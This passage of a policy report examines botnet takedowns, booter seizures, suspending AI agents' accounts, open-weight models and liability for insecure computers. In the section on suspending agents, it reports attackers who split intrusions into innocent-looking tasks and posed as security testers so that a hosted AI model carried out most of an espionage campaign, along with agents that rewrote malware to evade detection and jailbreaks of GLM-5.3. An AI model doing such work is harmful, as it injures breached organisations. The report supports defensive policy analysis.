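where *H* is the number at the peak, *t*ₚ is the week of the peak and γ is the weekly rate of decline. The median country had a γ of 0.009, which means that infections fell by 37% a year and took about 77 weeks to halve. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years.

Infections also kept rising long after the coalition had cut off the attackers, and peaked in most countries around the end of 2010. This happened because a sinkhole stops only the harm that depends on new instructions, and the worm could copy itself to new machines without any.

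Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had national centres that helped internet providers notify customers and clean their computers. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that infections fell faster in those countries (*p* = 0.54). Because so few countries had a centre, the test could have missed a modest benefit, but it would probably have detected a large one. Some providers may have ignored the infections because the botnet was no longer dangerous.

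A computer that no longer obeyed Conficker's creators could still attack outsiders for somebody else. About 15% of the IP addresses in the sinkhole of GameoverZeus, a newer and more serious botnet, also appeared in Conficker's sinkhole. The figure falls to 6% if the two lists are compared day by day, which reduces the confusion caused by changing addresses. Both figures are surprisingly high, since each botnet had infected only a small share of internet users.

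### Emotet's ten-month absence

The criminals behind Emotet rented out access to computers they had infected, and their customers used that access to steal data or install ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In January 2021, authorities from eight countries took control of the botnet's several hundred servers and redirected the infected machines to police servers, according to Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). Dutch police also found a database of stolen email addresses and passwords, and set up a website where people could check whether they were in it.

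The police then used Emotet's own update system to send the machines a file set to delete the malware on 25 April. The delay gave owners about three months to look for anything else that Emotet's customers had installed.

Emotet came back in mid-November, when computers infected with TrickBot, a separate botnet, began downloading a new version of it. TrickBot's operators had previously used Emotet's access to victims, and now Emotet used TrickBot's. The police had cleaned the machines, but the people who knew how to rebuild Emotet still had its code and a partner that controlled other infected computers.

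Ten months is a long time for botnet takedowns. *Marked for Disruption* (2021), a study of malware networks that the authorities have targeted, cites earlier research in which most takedowns had little effect after six weeks. It warns that criminals who escape prosecution may rebuild and make the next version harder to disrupt.

### Qakbot and Operation Endgame

Qakbot spread through spam emails and gave several ransomware groups initial access to their victims. In August 2023, the FBI got into its infrastructure, redirected the botnet's traffic through FBI servers and sent the infected computers a command to download an uninstaller. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* reports that the FBI identified more than 700,000 infected computers, over 200,000 of them in the United States. The authorities also seized about $8.6 million in cryptocurrency.

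The larger figure counts machines that the FBI found, but the FBI probably cleaned far fewer. Krebs on Security (2023) reports that the operation removed Qakbot from tens of thousands of computers. A machine could receive the uninstaller only if it was switched on and contacted the botnet while the FBI controlled the traffic.

New emails carrying Qakbot appeared in small numbers that December, less than four months after the takedown. In May 2025, American prosecutors charged a Russian man, Rustam Gallyamov, with leading the group. They alleged that he and his partners continued after losing the botnet by finding other ways into companies' networks, such as flooding employees with unwanted email and then posing as the IT staff who could fix the problem.

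European and North American police have since tried to deal with this through repeated takedowns. Their joint campaign, Operation Endgame, took down more than 100 servers in May 2024, about 300 in May 2025 and 1,025 in November 2025. The second round also led to arrest warrants for 20 people. Its targets included Qakbot, along with two targets from the first round, TrickBot and Bumblebee.

Those numbers measure how much the police seized, not how many attacks the campaign prevented. Estimating prevented attacks would require a comparison with what the criminals would otherwise have done. Repeated seizures probably do more good than single ones because they keep forcing the criminals to spend time and money on rebuilding, but the same names returned in the second round, which suggests that a year was enough for some groups to recover.

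Even a shutdown command sent directly to the infected machines can leave a botnet partly active. In August 2023, someone sent one to Mozi, a peer-to-peer botnet made up largely of routers and cameras. The command disabled much of the botnet, but a significant fraction was still active nearly two years later.

### The dispute over changing strangers' computers

To remove malware remotely, the police have to run their own software on computers whose owners have not agreed to it and usually do not know that they are infected. The argument for this is that waiting for owners to act does not work. Conficker infections persisted even though victims had six years, free removal tools and, in some countries, a national centre to help them. Meanwhile, outsiders suffer spam and attacks to which they have not consented either.

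The most serious practical objection is that the removal might go wrong. In 2008, researchers at the security company TippingPoint took over part of the Kraken botnet and realised they could remove the malware from its machines. They disagreed about whether to do so and left the machines alone. One of them worried that a computer might crash while somebody's life depended on it. The risk grows with the size of the operation. If an uninstaller disabled only one computer in 10,000, sending it to 700,000 computers would disable 70, and the police could not know beforehand whether any of them were in a hospital.

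Sinkholing is less intrusive but can also do damage. In June 2013, Microsoft worked with the FBI to redirect about 1,400 botnets built with the Citadel malware to Microsoft's servers. According to *On the Reverse Engineering of the Citadel Botnet* (2014), the operation also affected decoy computers that researchers were using to identify and locate the criminals.

People also disagree about who may authorise a removal. The FBI obtained court orders for the Qakbot operation. Since December 2016, a single American judge has been able to approve a warrant for hijacked computers in five or more judicial districts. Civil-liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation opposed that change because it allows the police to hack the victims of a crime. American judges also have no authority over computers abroad, where up to 500,000 of the Qakbot machines were located. Six other countries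 took part in the operation, but the infections were worldwide.

The U.S. Department of Justice answered some of these concerns by keeping the operation narrow. It says the FBI accessed only what Qakbot's operators had installed and did not read or change the owners' files. This left any ransomware already on the machines in place, so the FBI worked with organisations such as Shadowserver to notify victims.

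A narrow, court-approved removal seems justified when infected machines are attacking people and defenders may soon lose control of the sinkhole. With GameoverZeus, attackers and defenders fought over the machines for some time, and every machine the attackers won back could be used against outsiders again. Removal is harder to justify for a botnet like Conficker, where defenders held the command channel for years. It would mainly have benefited the machines' owners, who could have been asked first.

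### Suspending an agent's account

An agent that uses a hosted model has to call the provider before every action, just as a bot has to contact its command server for instructions. The provider already controls the model's server, so it can stop responding to the agent without a court order or any change to the operator's machine.

The best-documented example is the spying campaign that a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group ran through Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the attackers built software that divided each break-in into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own, and passed them to separate agents. They also told the model that they worked for security companies and were testing clients' defences.

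The AI did 80% to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack, such as whether to start breaking in or which data to take.

Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025 because the activity lasted so long. At its peak, the agents made thousands of requests, often several a second, which no human hacker could have matched. The company spent the next ten days working out the extent of the operation. It banned accounts as it found them, notified victims where it thought it appropriate and worked with the authorities. The group had targeted about 30 organisations and broken into a handful.

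Ten days is quick for an investigation but slow compared with an agent's attacks. In Anthropic's examples, the AI took one to four hours to get from the first scan of a target to a foothold inside it, and two to six hours to copy and sort a database. Even at the slowest of these speeds, the AI could have completed that sequence 24 times through an account that stayed open for all ten days. Banning accounts one by one limits this damage, but it also warns the attackers, who can move their work to accounts the provider has not found yet. The police usually avoid this problem by seizing all of a botnet's servers on the same day, but this leaves the botnet running until they are ready.

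A stolen account makes the investigation harder. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals, apparently linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters, who stole customers' access keys for AI models while breaking into companies. They used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Cancelling that key would have been enough, whereas suspending the whole account would have hurt the innocent customer it was stolen from.

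Bans are common. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, including only cases with enough detail to study. This figure measures enforcement, as does the number of servers seized in Operation Endgame. To judge how well the bans protect outsiders, we would also need to know how many of the people behind those accounts soon found another way to continue.

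#### What a suspension leaves behind

Suspending the account stops the agent from acting further, but what it has already done can still cause harm. In the espionage campaign, the agents had created hidden accounts on victims' systems, and the attackers appear to have handed their access to other teams. Banning the attackers could not close those back doors, so notifying the victims was at least as important.

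The museum would have the same problem. The script does not need the model, so the flood would continue after the provider suspended the account, much as Conficker kept spreading after it lost its command servers.

The provider could try the equivalent of an uninstaller by answering the agent's next call to the model with a command to stop every script the agent had started. The software around the agent would carry out this command as it does other actions the model picks. Operators could agree to this in the provider's terms of service, which would avoid much of the objection to the Qakbot operation. But the provider cannot see everything that runs on the host and might stop a program the operator needs. A safer version would stop only processes that the agent's software had recorded the agent starting.

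This would help mainly with careless operators. A hostile one could set up his software to ignore the command.

### Open-weight models have no account to suspend

An operator who downloads an open-weight model has, in effect, a command server that nobody else controls. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that developers permanently lose the power to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model once they release its weights. They can still train a model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can often reverse that training easily.

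The protection that account suspension offers therefore depends partly on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. The latest estimate for hacking ability comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which compares models on an index of cyber skill. The best open-weight model is Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the successor to the model that Hugging Face used to analyse the attack on its systems. GLM-5.3 scores about as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier.

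In July 2026, AISI found a gap of four to seven months, using its own tests and two older open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Its 2025 measurements were mostly six to ten months. The two newest estimates come from different tests, so they do not show that the gap has widened since July. By either estimate, a hacking skill that today requires an account with a provider will probably be available without one in well under a year.

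Open-weight models are also cheap to run. In AISI's simulated attacks on a company network, a long run cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

GLM-5.3 can already do real damage. *Open-weight models*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, describes an October 2026 experiment in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six releases of the Firefox web browser for roughly $1,000 each. It worked from security fixes, whose code Firefox's developers publish before users receive the update. The attacks would have needed only one click from the victim.

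*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques did not work against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but AISI also found that refusals hardly hindered its tests of earlier open-weight models.

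Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that defenders can use these abilities too. The gap also gives defenders some time to find and fix weaknesses with the best closed models before attackers have equally capable models without safeguards. Large software companies can do a lot in six months, but the museum probably won't have installed the fixes by then.

### What cloud hosts could still switch off

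The most capable open-weight models are too large for an ordinary home computer, so many operators rent servers with specialised chips. An agent also needs an internet connection, and a hostile operator will often rent additional machines to hide where an attack comes from. Each company that supplies these servers or the connection can interrupt the agent.

| What the agent depends on | Who can switch it off | What that stops | How a hostile operator can recover |
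| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An account with a model provider | The provider | New decisions by the agent, but not scripts already running | Open another account or use an open-weight model |
| A rented server that runs an open-weight model | The cloud host | New decisions by every agent that uses the server | Copy the model to another host |
| A rented machine that sends the agent's traffic | The cloud host | The attack from that machine, including any scripts | Rent another machine |
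| A domain name used for phishing or for commands | The registrar or registry | Visits to the fake site and contact with infected machines | Register another name |
| A computer at the operator's home | The internet provider | All of the computer's traffic | Use another connection |

One of the criminals in Anthropic's 2026 report used ten machines rented from Amazon's cloud service to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and keys that programmers had left in the code. Amazon could have stopped that search by shutting down the machines, whichever AI model the criminal was using.

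The machine that sends the attack is the easiest to find because its address appears in the victim's records. Shutting it down also stops any scripts running on it, which would make this the best remedy for the victim. A server that only runs a model is much harder to recognise because it exchanges text with other machines, as any honest customer's AI service does, and the hosting company normally can't read the text. But the company may be able to find the server by checking which servers the attacking machine had been contacting. If 50 attacking machines depended on one model server, switching it off would leave all 50 without new instructions.

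AI makes it easier to recover from such a shutdown. Anthropic's report describes a suspected Russian espionage group whose agents acquired servers, registered domain names and set up phishing sites with little human help. When security products detected the group's malware, agents rewrote it until it went undetected. They then put the new version on disposable servers, so losing one would hardly have slowed the group.

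A cloud host would therefore do better to suspend all of a customer's rented machines and services at the same time, and to stop that customer from renting more. It could look for the customer's other accounts by matching payment details, login keys or setup files. This requires some knowledge of who the customers are. Stricter identity checks would also burden honest customers, so a host could reserve them for people who want to rent large amounts of computing power or send unusual amounts of traffic.

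Hosts will also lose some of this power as smaller models improve. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models that run on a consumer graphics card catch up with the best AI systems within a year. The estimate covered general ability rather than hacking, but it suggests that a hostile operator who waits long enough can run the model at home. The operator would still need an internet connection to reach victims, and probably rented machines to hide it.

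When a host stops a machine, it should freeze the machine and keep a copy of the disk instead of deleting everything. The disk may hold the agent's instructions, stolen passwords and a list of the organisations the agent has broken into. The host or the police could use that list to warn victims who have not noticed the intrusion.

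## Seizures of DDoS-for-hire websites

Police have also seized booters, which are websites that sell distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks to people who could not launch one themselves. A DDoS attack floods a website or internet connection with traffic from many machines until it stops working. Researchers counted attacks before and after several of these seizures. The largest operation they studied cut attacks by 20% to 40% at most, and only for about six weeks.

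### How the business works

The name "booter" comes from gamers who pay to "boot" an opponent out of an online match. Booters claim to let customers test their own servers. In practice, a customer pays a few dollars, or about $20 for a month of unlimited use, and chooses a victim (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing the Aftermath*). Each attack usually lasts five to ten minutes. Most booter attacks use forged addresses to bounce traffic off other people's servers, known as reflectors.

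The attacks these websites sell are too weak to bring down a major website, but they can overwhelm a home connection or an unprotected server. For *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), Kopp, Santanna and colleagues bought attacks on their own equipment. Ordinary subscriptions cost $8 to $20 and produced an average of 1.4 gigabits a second. A $179 premium package advertised at 80 gigabits a second or more delivered about 20.

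Many booters only take orders and pass them to a larger booter that carries out the attacks. At the sites police seized in 2022 and 2023, ten suppliers received 97% of the automated orders. Seizing a supplier can therefore disable several booters. When police took down the booter Webstresser in April 2018, several smaller booters disappeared too, probably because they had relied on it.

Booters also depend on shared forums and payment companies to find customers and collect money. *Booting the Booters*, by Collier, Thomas and colleagues, examines the October 2016 closure of the booter section of Hack Forums, a large hacking forum. The forum's owner closed the section after a phone conversation with an FBI agent. Attacks fell by 30% for 13 weeks, which was longer than the effect of any police operation in the study. Payment companies can also disrupt booters. After PayPal closed booters' accounts,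 only 11% of the PayPal customers of one large booter, vDOS, switched to Bitcoin.

Takedowns can also provoke revenge. Attacks worldwide fell by about a fifth for three weeks after the Webstresser operation, but attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled. Collier and colleagues think customers or operators were retaliating against the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

### The seizure of December 2018

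On 19 December 2018, the FBI seized 15 booter domain names and announced three arrests. Kopp and colleagues examined traffic records from two internet providers and a large internet exchange, a facility where networks pass traffic to each other. They compared the 30 and 40 days before the seizure with periods of the same length after it.

Traffic to reflectors fell sharply. Packets sent to memcached servers, a common type of reflector, dropped to 22.5% of their earlier level at the exchange in the 30-day comparison, and to 7% at one of the providers. But the researchers found no significant fall in the traffic from reflectors to victims or in the number of victims under attack. They concluded that seizing the websites had not helped victims, because the reflectors stayed online for others to use.

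Collier and colleagues studied the same seizure and found that attacks fell by about a third for ten weeks. They used decoy servers that pose as reflectors and record the targets of attacks. Their model used almost three years of data, and they suggest that Kopp and colleagues saw a smaller effect because they had only four months, which can't show how attacks normally vary with the seasons.

The two teams also counted different things. To avoid false alarms, Kopp and colleagues counted a victim only if it received more than a gigabit a second from more than ten reflectors. The attacks they had bought averaged 1.4 gigabits a second in total, and typically only about a fifth of that traffic arrived through the exchange's shared connections, so many booter attacks were probably too small to meet the threshold. The decoys are therefore the better guide to the number of attacks, but the threshold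 does not explain why the total traffic reaching victims held up.

One seized booter returned under a new domain name and was among the world's million most visited websites within three days. Its operator had registered the domain six months earlier, and customers' old logins still worked.

### The waves of 2022 and 2023

In December 2022, police in the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands tried again on a larger scale and seized the websites of about half of all working booters. A second wave of seizures followed in May 2023.

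| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Booters seized | 48 | 11, nine of them for the second time |
| Booters that returned | 25 (52%) | 11 (100%) |
| Median time to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Effect on attacks | 20% to 40% fewer, for about six weeks | No significant change |

Vu and colleagues could track customers as well as attacks because the police redirected the seized domains to a warning page that the researchers hosted. The page logged 20.7 million requests. The researchers also used a commercial web-traffic service to estimate visits to other booters, and read booters' Telegram channels, where operators announced new addresses.

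Revived sites were usually near copies of the old ones but attracted 80% to 90% fewer visits. Attacks still recovered. The two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both waves of seizures, and new small booters replaced much of the lost business.

The second wave of seizures probably had so little effect because the first had already driven out the less determined operators. Those who remained had learned to prepare. Among the nine booters seized twice, the median time from registering a new domain to reopening was one hour.

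#### Separating the seizure from Christmas

Attacks rise and fall with school holidays and new techniques, so a drop after a seizure may have another cause. Vu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the weekly number of attacks:

log(expected attacks) = long-term trend + effect of the month + β × seizure

The last variable is 1 in the weeks when the seizure might have had an effect and 0 otherwise. Its coefficient β multiplies the expected number of attacks in those weeks by e^β. For example, a β of −0.50 multiplies that number by 0.61, which means 39% fewer attacks than expected from the trend and the time of year.

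They fitted the model separately to several sets of attack records. Hopscotch and AmpPot are networks of decoy reflectors, and the company NETSCOUT collects alerts from the networks it helps protect. The table covers attacks that use UDP, the protocol most reflected attacks exploit. The percentages are converted from the published coefficients.

| Data | Weekly attacks before and after the 2022 seizure | Modelled effect of the seizure | Modelled effect of Christmas 2021, with no seizure |
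| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopscotch | 45,000 to 25,000 | 39% fewer | 37% fewer |
| AmpPot | 80,000 to 40,000 | 43% fewer | No significant change |
| NETSCOUT | 100,000 to 70,000 | 16% fewer | 18% fewer |

Attacks also fell by 13% in booters' self-reported totals, so all four sources show a significant drop. A serious problem, shown in the last column, is that in two of the datasets the model estimates a drop of about the same size a year earlier, when police had seized nothing. The estimates are also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 3% to 62% for Hopscotch. The researchers also chose the length of each effect partly by testing what fitted the data, which can make an effect look larger than it was.

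The timing is better evidence that the seizure had an effect. APNIC's *Global DDoS-for-hire takedown* (2023), an analysis by a NETSCOUT researcher, compares one common type of reflected attack across the two winters. These attacks declined gradually in 2021 but dropped suddenly in 2022 at the time of the seizure. Police probably prevented some attacks, but Vu and colleagues treat the measured fall as an upper limit on the effect.

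### What six weeks are worth

Suppose the whole fall in NETSCOUT's figures was due to the seizure and lasted exactly six weeks:

attacks avoided = (100,000 − 70,000) × 6 = 180,000

The same calculation gives 120,000 for Hopscotch and 240,000 for AmpPot. These figures can't be added because the datasets may record the same attacks.

These assumptions favor a high estimate. If attacks recovered steadily over the six weeks instead of all at once, the NETSCOUT figure halves to 90,000. If Christmas also caused half of the fall, it halves again to 45,000. At five to ten minutes per attack, preventing 45,000 attacks would avert 3,750 to 7,500 hours of disruption, a worthwhile result for one operation.

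Even with the generous assumptions, a 30% reduction for six weeks prevents only about 3.5% of a year's attacks. Police would need almost nine equally successful operations a year to keep attacks at the lower level, and the second wave suggests that they could not count on equal success.

Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*, a summary by the researchers, argues for continuing the seizures anyway. Each wave takes up operators' time and makes customers unsure which sites are safe, and police can time the waves for holidays. Some operators gave up after the 2022 seizures. Of the 48 booters seized that year, 23 never returned, and two of their operators advertised their domains and source code or looked for freelance work. The researchers would consider it a success if booters became a niche service for committed criminals instead of an easy purchase for teenagers.

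That argument is reasonable, but it depends on reducing demand. If the customers remain, somebody will open another shop.

### Deterring the customers

Booter customers seem easier to deter than most criminals. Many believe that buying an attack is legal, and few try to hide. Only about 2% of visits to the seized sites came through a public proxy or similar service, and none came through Tor.

The UK's National Crime Agency set up fake DDoS-for-hire websites. Krebs on Security reports that people who registered got no attack tools, and investigators collected their details. The sites then warned them about the law. The fake sites received 7,001 visits in the two months around the first wave, but interest faded after about a week. Their more lasting purpose was to spread distrust, and at least one forum user advised others to avoid such sites completely.

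Search advertisements may have achieved more for less money. From December 2017 to June 2018, the NCA spent a few thousand pounds on warnings that appeared when people in the UK searched for booters. The number of attacks on the UK stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on the United States kept rising. UK growth resumed a few months after the campaign ended. This evidence comes from comparing two countries rather than from a randomised trial, and similar campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results.

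The wording of warnings may matter too. Moneva, Leukfeldt and Klijnsoon tested advertisements and found that social messages drew more engagement than the traditional threats of punishment, though a person who clicks on a warning may still buy an attack.

### The waves since 2024

Police seized another 27 booters in December 2024. The security company DigiCert recorded 84% fewer attacks in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier. Its *2025 DDoS Biannual Report* (2025) credits the police with some of the fall, but also attributes part of it to a change in the company's alert thresholds. DigiCert's figure is poor evidence of a worldwide decline, both because of that change and because the company recorded only 15,260 attacks in those six months, while NETSCOUT's *DDoS Threat Intelligence Report 1H 2025* (2025) counts more than eight million.

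The next large operation, in April 2026, put more emphasis on customers. Police in 21 countries sent more than 75,000 warnings to people they had identified as users, took down 53 domains and made four arrests, according to Security Affairs' *Operation PowerOFF* (2026). American authorities also searched the servers behind some of the websites, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities conduct cyber operations as part of global crackdown*. That is a sensible change, since a domain name is much easier to replace than a supplier's servers.

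A booter can keep operating for years after losing a domain. American authorities seized one of NightmareStresser's domains in 2022, but the service was still running when they acted against it again in September 2026. *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform* (Greig, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 550,000 users. *FBI takes down one of the longest-running DDoS-for-hire services* (Markovic, 2026) reports that customers had used it to launch hundreds of thousands of attacks.

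### Services that rent out agents

In April 2025, NETSCOUT reported that about nine in ten booters already offered AI that gets past CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block bots. This AI is far less capable than an agent that can find a victim and break in. The criminals described under botnet takedowns used a stolen model key for their own attacks on companies, but someone with such a key could also sell other people access to the model.

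A business that rented out harmful agents would probably resemble a booter, with a website for customers and a supplier behind it. The experience with booters suggests these answers to the five questions:

1. **Where is the control point?** The website is easy to seize but also easy to replace. The supplier's model account is a better target, or its rented server if it uses an open-weight model. Closing either could stop many customers' agents at once.
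2. **Who pays, and who benefits?** Police and providers do the work, and strangers benefit. A provider has its own reason to cut off a reseller that uses stolen keys, because honest customers would otherwise get the bills. It has less reason to cut off one that pays.
3. **Must someone identify the operator first?** Police can seize a domain without knowing who runs the site. They need names to arrest the sellers or warn the buyers.
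4. **Is it fast enough?** A seizure requires evidence and court approval, so it would come too late for people the agents had already attacked. It can only prevent later attacks.
5. **Does it work against hostile operators and open-weight models?** Only for a while. The seller will try to reopen, but buyers who can't run an agent themselves lose access until they find another shop, whichever model it uses.

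Police already make test purchases from booters, and investigators could look for the supplier of rented agents in the same way. They could rent an agent, direct it at a server they own, and leave a code there of the kind Chocron and colleagues propose. If the supplier used a hosted model, the model's provider could use the code to find the supplier's account, and a single purchase might identify the company supplying a dozen shops. Tracing a booter's flood to its supplier would be harder, because different booters sometimes use the same reflectors and change them without warning.

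Warnings would probably deter fewer of these buyers. A teenager may think knocking a rival out of a game is harmless, but someone who rents an agent to steal from a company knows it is a crime. But a short interruption could be worth more, because a booter's flood usually ends within ten minutes, while a break-in can expose private data permanently. Preventing even a few hundred break-ins might justify an operation whose effect lasted only six weeks.

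## The debate over downstream liability for insecure computers

Taking down a botnet does not compensate the people it has already attacked, and they can rarely collect damages from the attacker. Chandler's *Liability for Botnet Attacks* describes a 2004 criminal case in which a businessman allegedly paid $1,000 for attacks on his competitors' websites. The hackers used other people's computers, and the attacks cost the victims more than $2 million.

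In the 2000s, lawyers and economists debated whether victims of computer attacks should be able to sue someone other than the attacker. Downstream liability is a party's legal responsibility when an attacker uses its insecure or badly run system to harm a stranger. In an early article, *Stepping on the Digital Scale*, Kenneally considered software makers, internet providers, web businesses and individual users as possible defendants. None of them meant harm, but each could have made an attack less likely.

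### The case for suing internet providers

The law often makes one party pay for harm that another caused. An employer, for example, usually has to pay for an accident its delivery driver causes at work. Lichtman and Posner (2004) use this example in *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable* to explain when such a rule makes sense.

If victims can find the driver and he can afford to pay, it hardly matters whether the law holds him or his employer liable, because they can divide the risk between them in his contract. But if he has no money, the employer can leave the liability with him and ignore most of the damage. Liability works even less well against people who write malicious software, because they are hard to trace and the most damaging worms have cost more than any individual could pay.

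Making someone else pay for a harm helps most when that party can prevent it cheaply. Economists call the party that can prevent it at the lowest cost the least-cost avoider. Lichtman and Posner think internet providers are well placed to prevent harm because they can see their customers' traffic. A provider could compare a customer's traffic with the usual pattern, much as a bank does to detect stolen cards, and phone the customer or slow the connection if the traffic looks unusual.

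Lichtman and Posner admit that they are not experts on the technology. They see this as a reason to use liability, which would leave the choice of precautions to experts. Çetin and colleagues' later experiment with quarantining infected devices suggests that Lichtman and Posner were right about what providers could do.

They also ask why providers had not already agreed to compensate one another for harm done by their customers. They answer that a large number of companies would have had to renegotiate the agreements every time the threats changed.

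### The case for suing software makers

In earlier work, Chandler imagined the victim of a flooding attack suing the maker of software so insecure that attackers could use its flaws to build a botnet. The 2001 worm Code Red worked in roughly this way. According to *Free Radicals in Cyberspace* (de Villiers, 2005), it spread through a common vulnerability and then tried to flood the White House website.

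Chandler argues that a company whose software runs on nearly every computer largely determines how secure the internet is for everyone, so it should owe a duty of care even to people who never bought its products. A single internet provider has a weaker connection to most victims, since even AOL, whose network had the most infected machines at the time, had only about 5% of the world's total. But better software would not stop people from opening infected attachments, so Chandler concludes that victims should be able to sue careless internet providers too.

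*Rebooting Cybertort Law* (Rustad and Koenig, 2005) proposes a narrower duty, under which providers would have to remove or block continuing harmful activity only after someone tells them about it. Under that rule, the museum could send a complaint and sue if the provider ignored it.

Rustad and Koenig also proposed a new tort, or civil wrong, called negligent enablement of cybercrime, which would let victims sue a software maker whose careless security had foreseeably helped a criminal. They complained that the industry blames skilled criminals and careless users instead of its own poor testing. Lawfare's *Bad Code* quotes that complaint with some sympathy, but warns that liability without realistic limits could crush the industry, because a single flaw can expose a huge number of computers.

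### What the victim would have to prove

Downstream victims have trouble establishing almost every element of a negligence claim. They must normally show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care. They must also show that this failure caused their loss, that the connection was close enough, and that the law compensates that kind of loss.

#### A criminal in between

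Courts traditionally did not hold a careless party liable if a criminal's deliberate act came between the carelessness and the harm. *More Is Different* (Heverly, 2020) cites a 1910 Kentucky case in which a man threw a match onto leaking gasoline. The company responsible for the leak could be liable if he had been careless, but not if he had started the fire on purpose.

Later courts were less strict when they thought the crime was foreseeable. Some held owners liable for leaving the keys in a vehicle that a thief then crashed, and a California court allowed a claim over an unlocked 26-ton bulldozer. Chandler uses the car cases to argue that providers should be liable for leaving botnets on their networks.

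Heverly thinks the comparison is unfair to the owner of an infected computer. In his version, the attacker hides under a parked car and throws rocks at people far away, while the car still works perfectly and its owner notices nothing.

#### No duty to protect strangers

People generally have a duty not to create dangers for others, but they rarely have a duty to protect strangers from someone else. It is unclear which rule applies to a person who connects an insecure computer to the internet. Henderson and Yarbrough argued in 2002 that courts should almost always find a duty, but Heverly points out that their argument relied on wording from a draft legal guide, and that the final version omitted this wording.

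Heverly would make the duty depend on how much computing and network power the owner controls. A large hosting company would have to secure its machines. A person with a laptop and a phone would have a duty only if those devices played a significant part in the attack. He is reluctant to set a threshold, but says a court might use 5%, 10% or 20% of the attacking machines.

#### Losses that are only financial

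A flooding attack usually reduces a business's sales without breaking anything. Courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases, partly because one mistake can cost an almost unlimited number of people money.

Chandler expects this to be a problem for victims of flooding attacks, but she points to an American case in which fishermen recovered lost profits from oil companies after a spill. She argues that the internet is a shared resource too, and that the companies best able to protect it should pay for damaging it.

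Heverly is more optimistic and thinks courts would probably treat an overloaded server as physically harmed, based on a line of cases that began with *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* in 2000. But those cases concerned deliberate interference with someone's property, so they may not help much in a negligence claim.

### One infected computer among 10,000

Even if the owner has a duty, the victim must show that the owner failed to take reasonable care. American courts sometimes use a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, in a case about a barge that had broken loose. Under the Hand formula, a party is negligent if it failed to take a precaution for which

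*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm without it, and *L* is the size of the loss.

Suppose a botnet of 10,000 home computers has a 50% chance of attacking an online shop this year, and the attack would cost the shop $400,000. Each computer contributes equally to the damage, and 2,000 of them belong to customers of the same internet provider. An owner could protect one computer for $60 a year in software and time. The provider could find an infected computer and help its owner clean it for $15.

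| | One owner | The provider |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computers it could protect or clean | 1 | 2,000 |
| Loss from those computers (*L*) | $40 | $80,000 |
| Expected loss (*P* × *L*) | $20 | $40,000 |
| Cost of the precaution (*B*) | $60 | $30,000 |
| Negligent for doing nothing? | No | Yes |

The provider is negligent because it can deal with each computer more cheaply, not because it is bigger. If it also had to spend $60 on each one, the precaution would cost $120,000 and the provider would not be negligent either.

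Whether the owner is negligent depends on how often the botnet attacks. If it were certain to carry out two such attacks a year, each computer would cause $80 of damage, and an owner who refused to spend $60 to secure it would be negligent. The shop still would not sue, because finding each owner and proving the case would cost far more than $80.

In some American states, however, a victim can collect the whole loss from any one of several negligent parties. The shop could then demand $400,000 from somebody whose computer had caused $40 of damage. Heverly thinks this would be unfair and gives it as another reason to exempt small owners from liability. Lichtman and Posner welcome the same rule for providers, who can afford to pay the victim and then recover the other providers' shares from them.

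#### Which computer caused the outage?

The example assumes that every computer adds a little to the damage, but a website often works until the traffic passes a certain level and then fails. Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's carelessness. If 5,000 computers were enough to take the shop offline, it would have failed without the owner's one computer. It would also have failed without the provider's 2,000, because 8,000 would remain. Every defendant could make the same argument, although together they caused the outage.

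Some courts avoid this result by asking whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm. A provider with 20% of the attacking computers might well meet that test, but an owner with 0.01% almost certainly would not.

### Whether providers would block too much

Hamdani, in *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs?*, objects that full liability would lead providers to censor too much, because their incentives differ from their users'. Suppose a customer brings in $50 of profit a year but has a 1% chance of causing a $10,000 claim. The provider expects to lose $50 a year by serving the customer and may cut them off, even if the connection is worth $500 to the customer.

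Lichtman and Posner reply that the provider could raise the price, since the customer in this example would gladly pay another $60. They accept that other people may also benefit from the customer being online, and that a higher price could drive away some people who should stay. But they would rather subsidise internet access than excuse providers from taking care. They compare this to a restaurant that brings business to nearby shops, which nobody considers a reason to suspend its health inspections.

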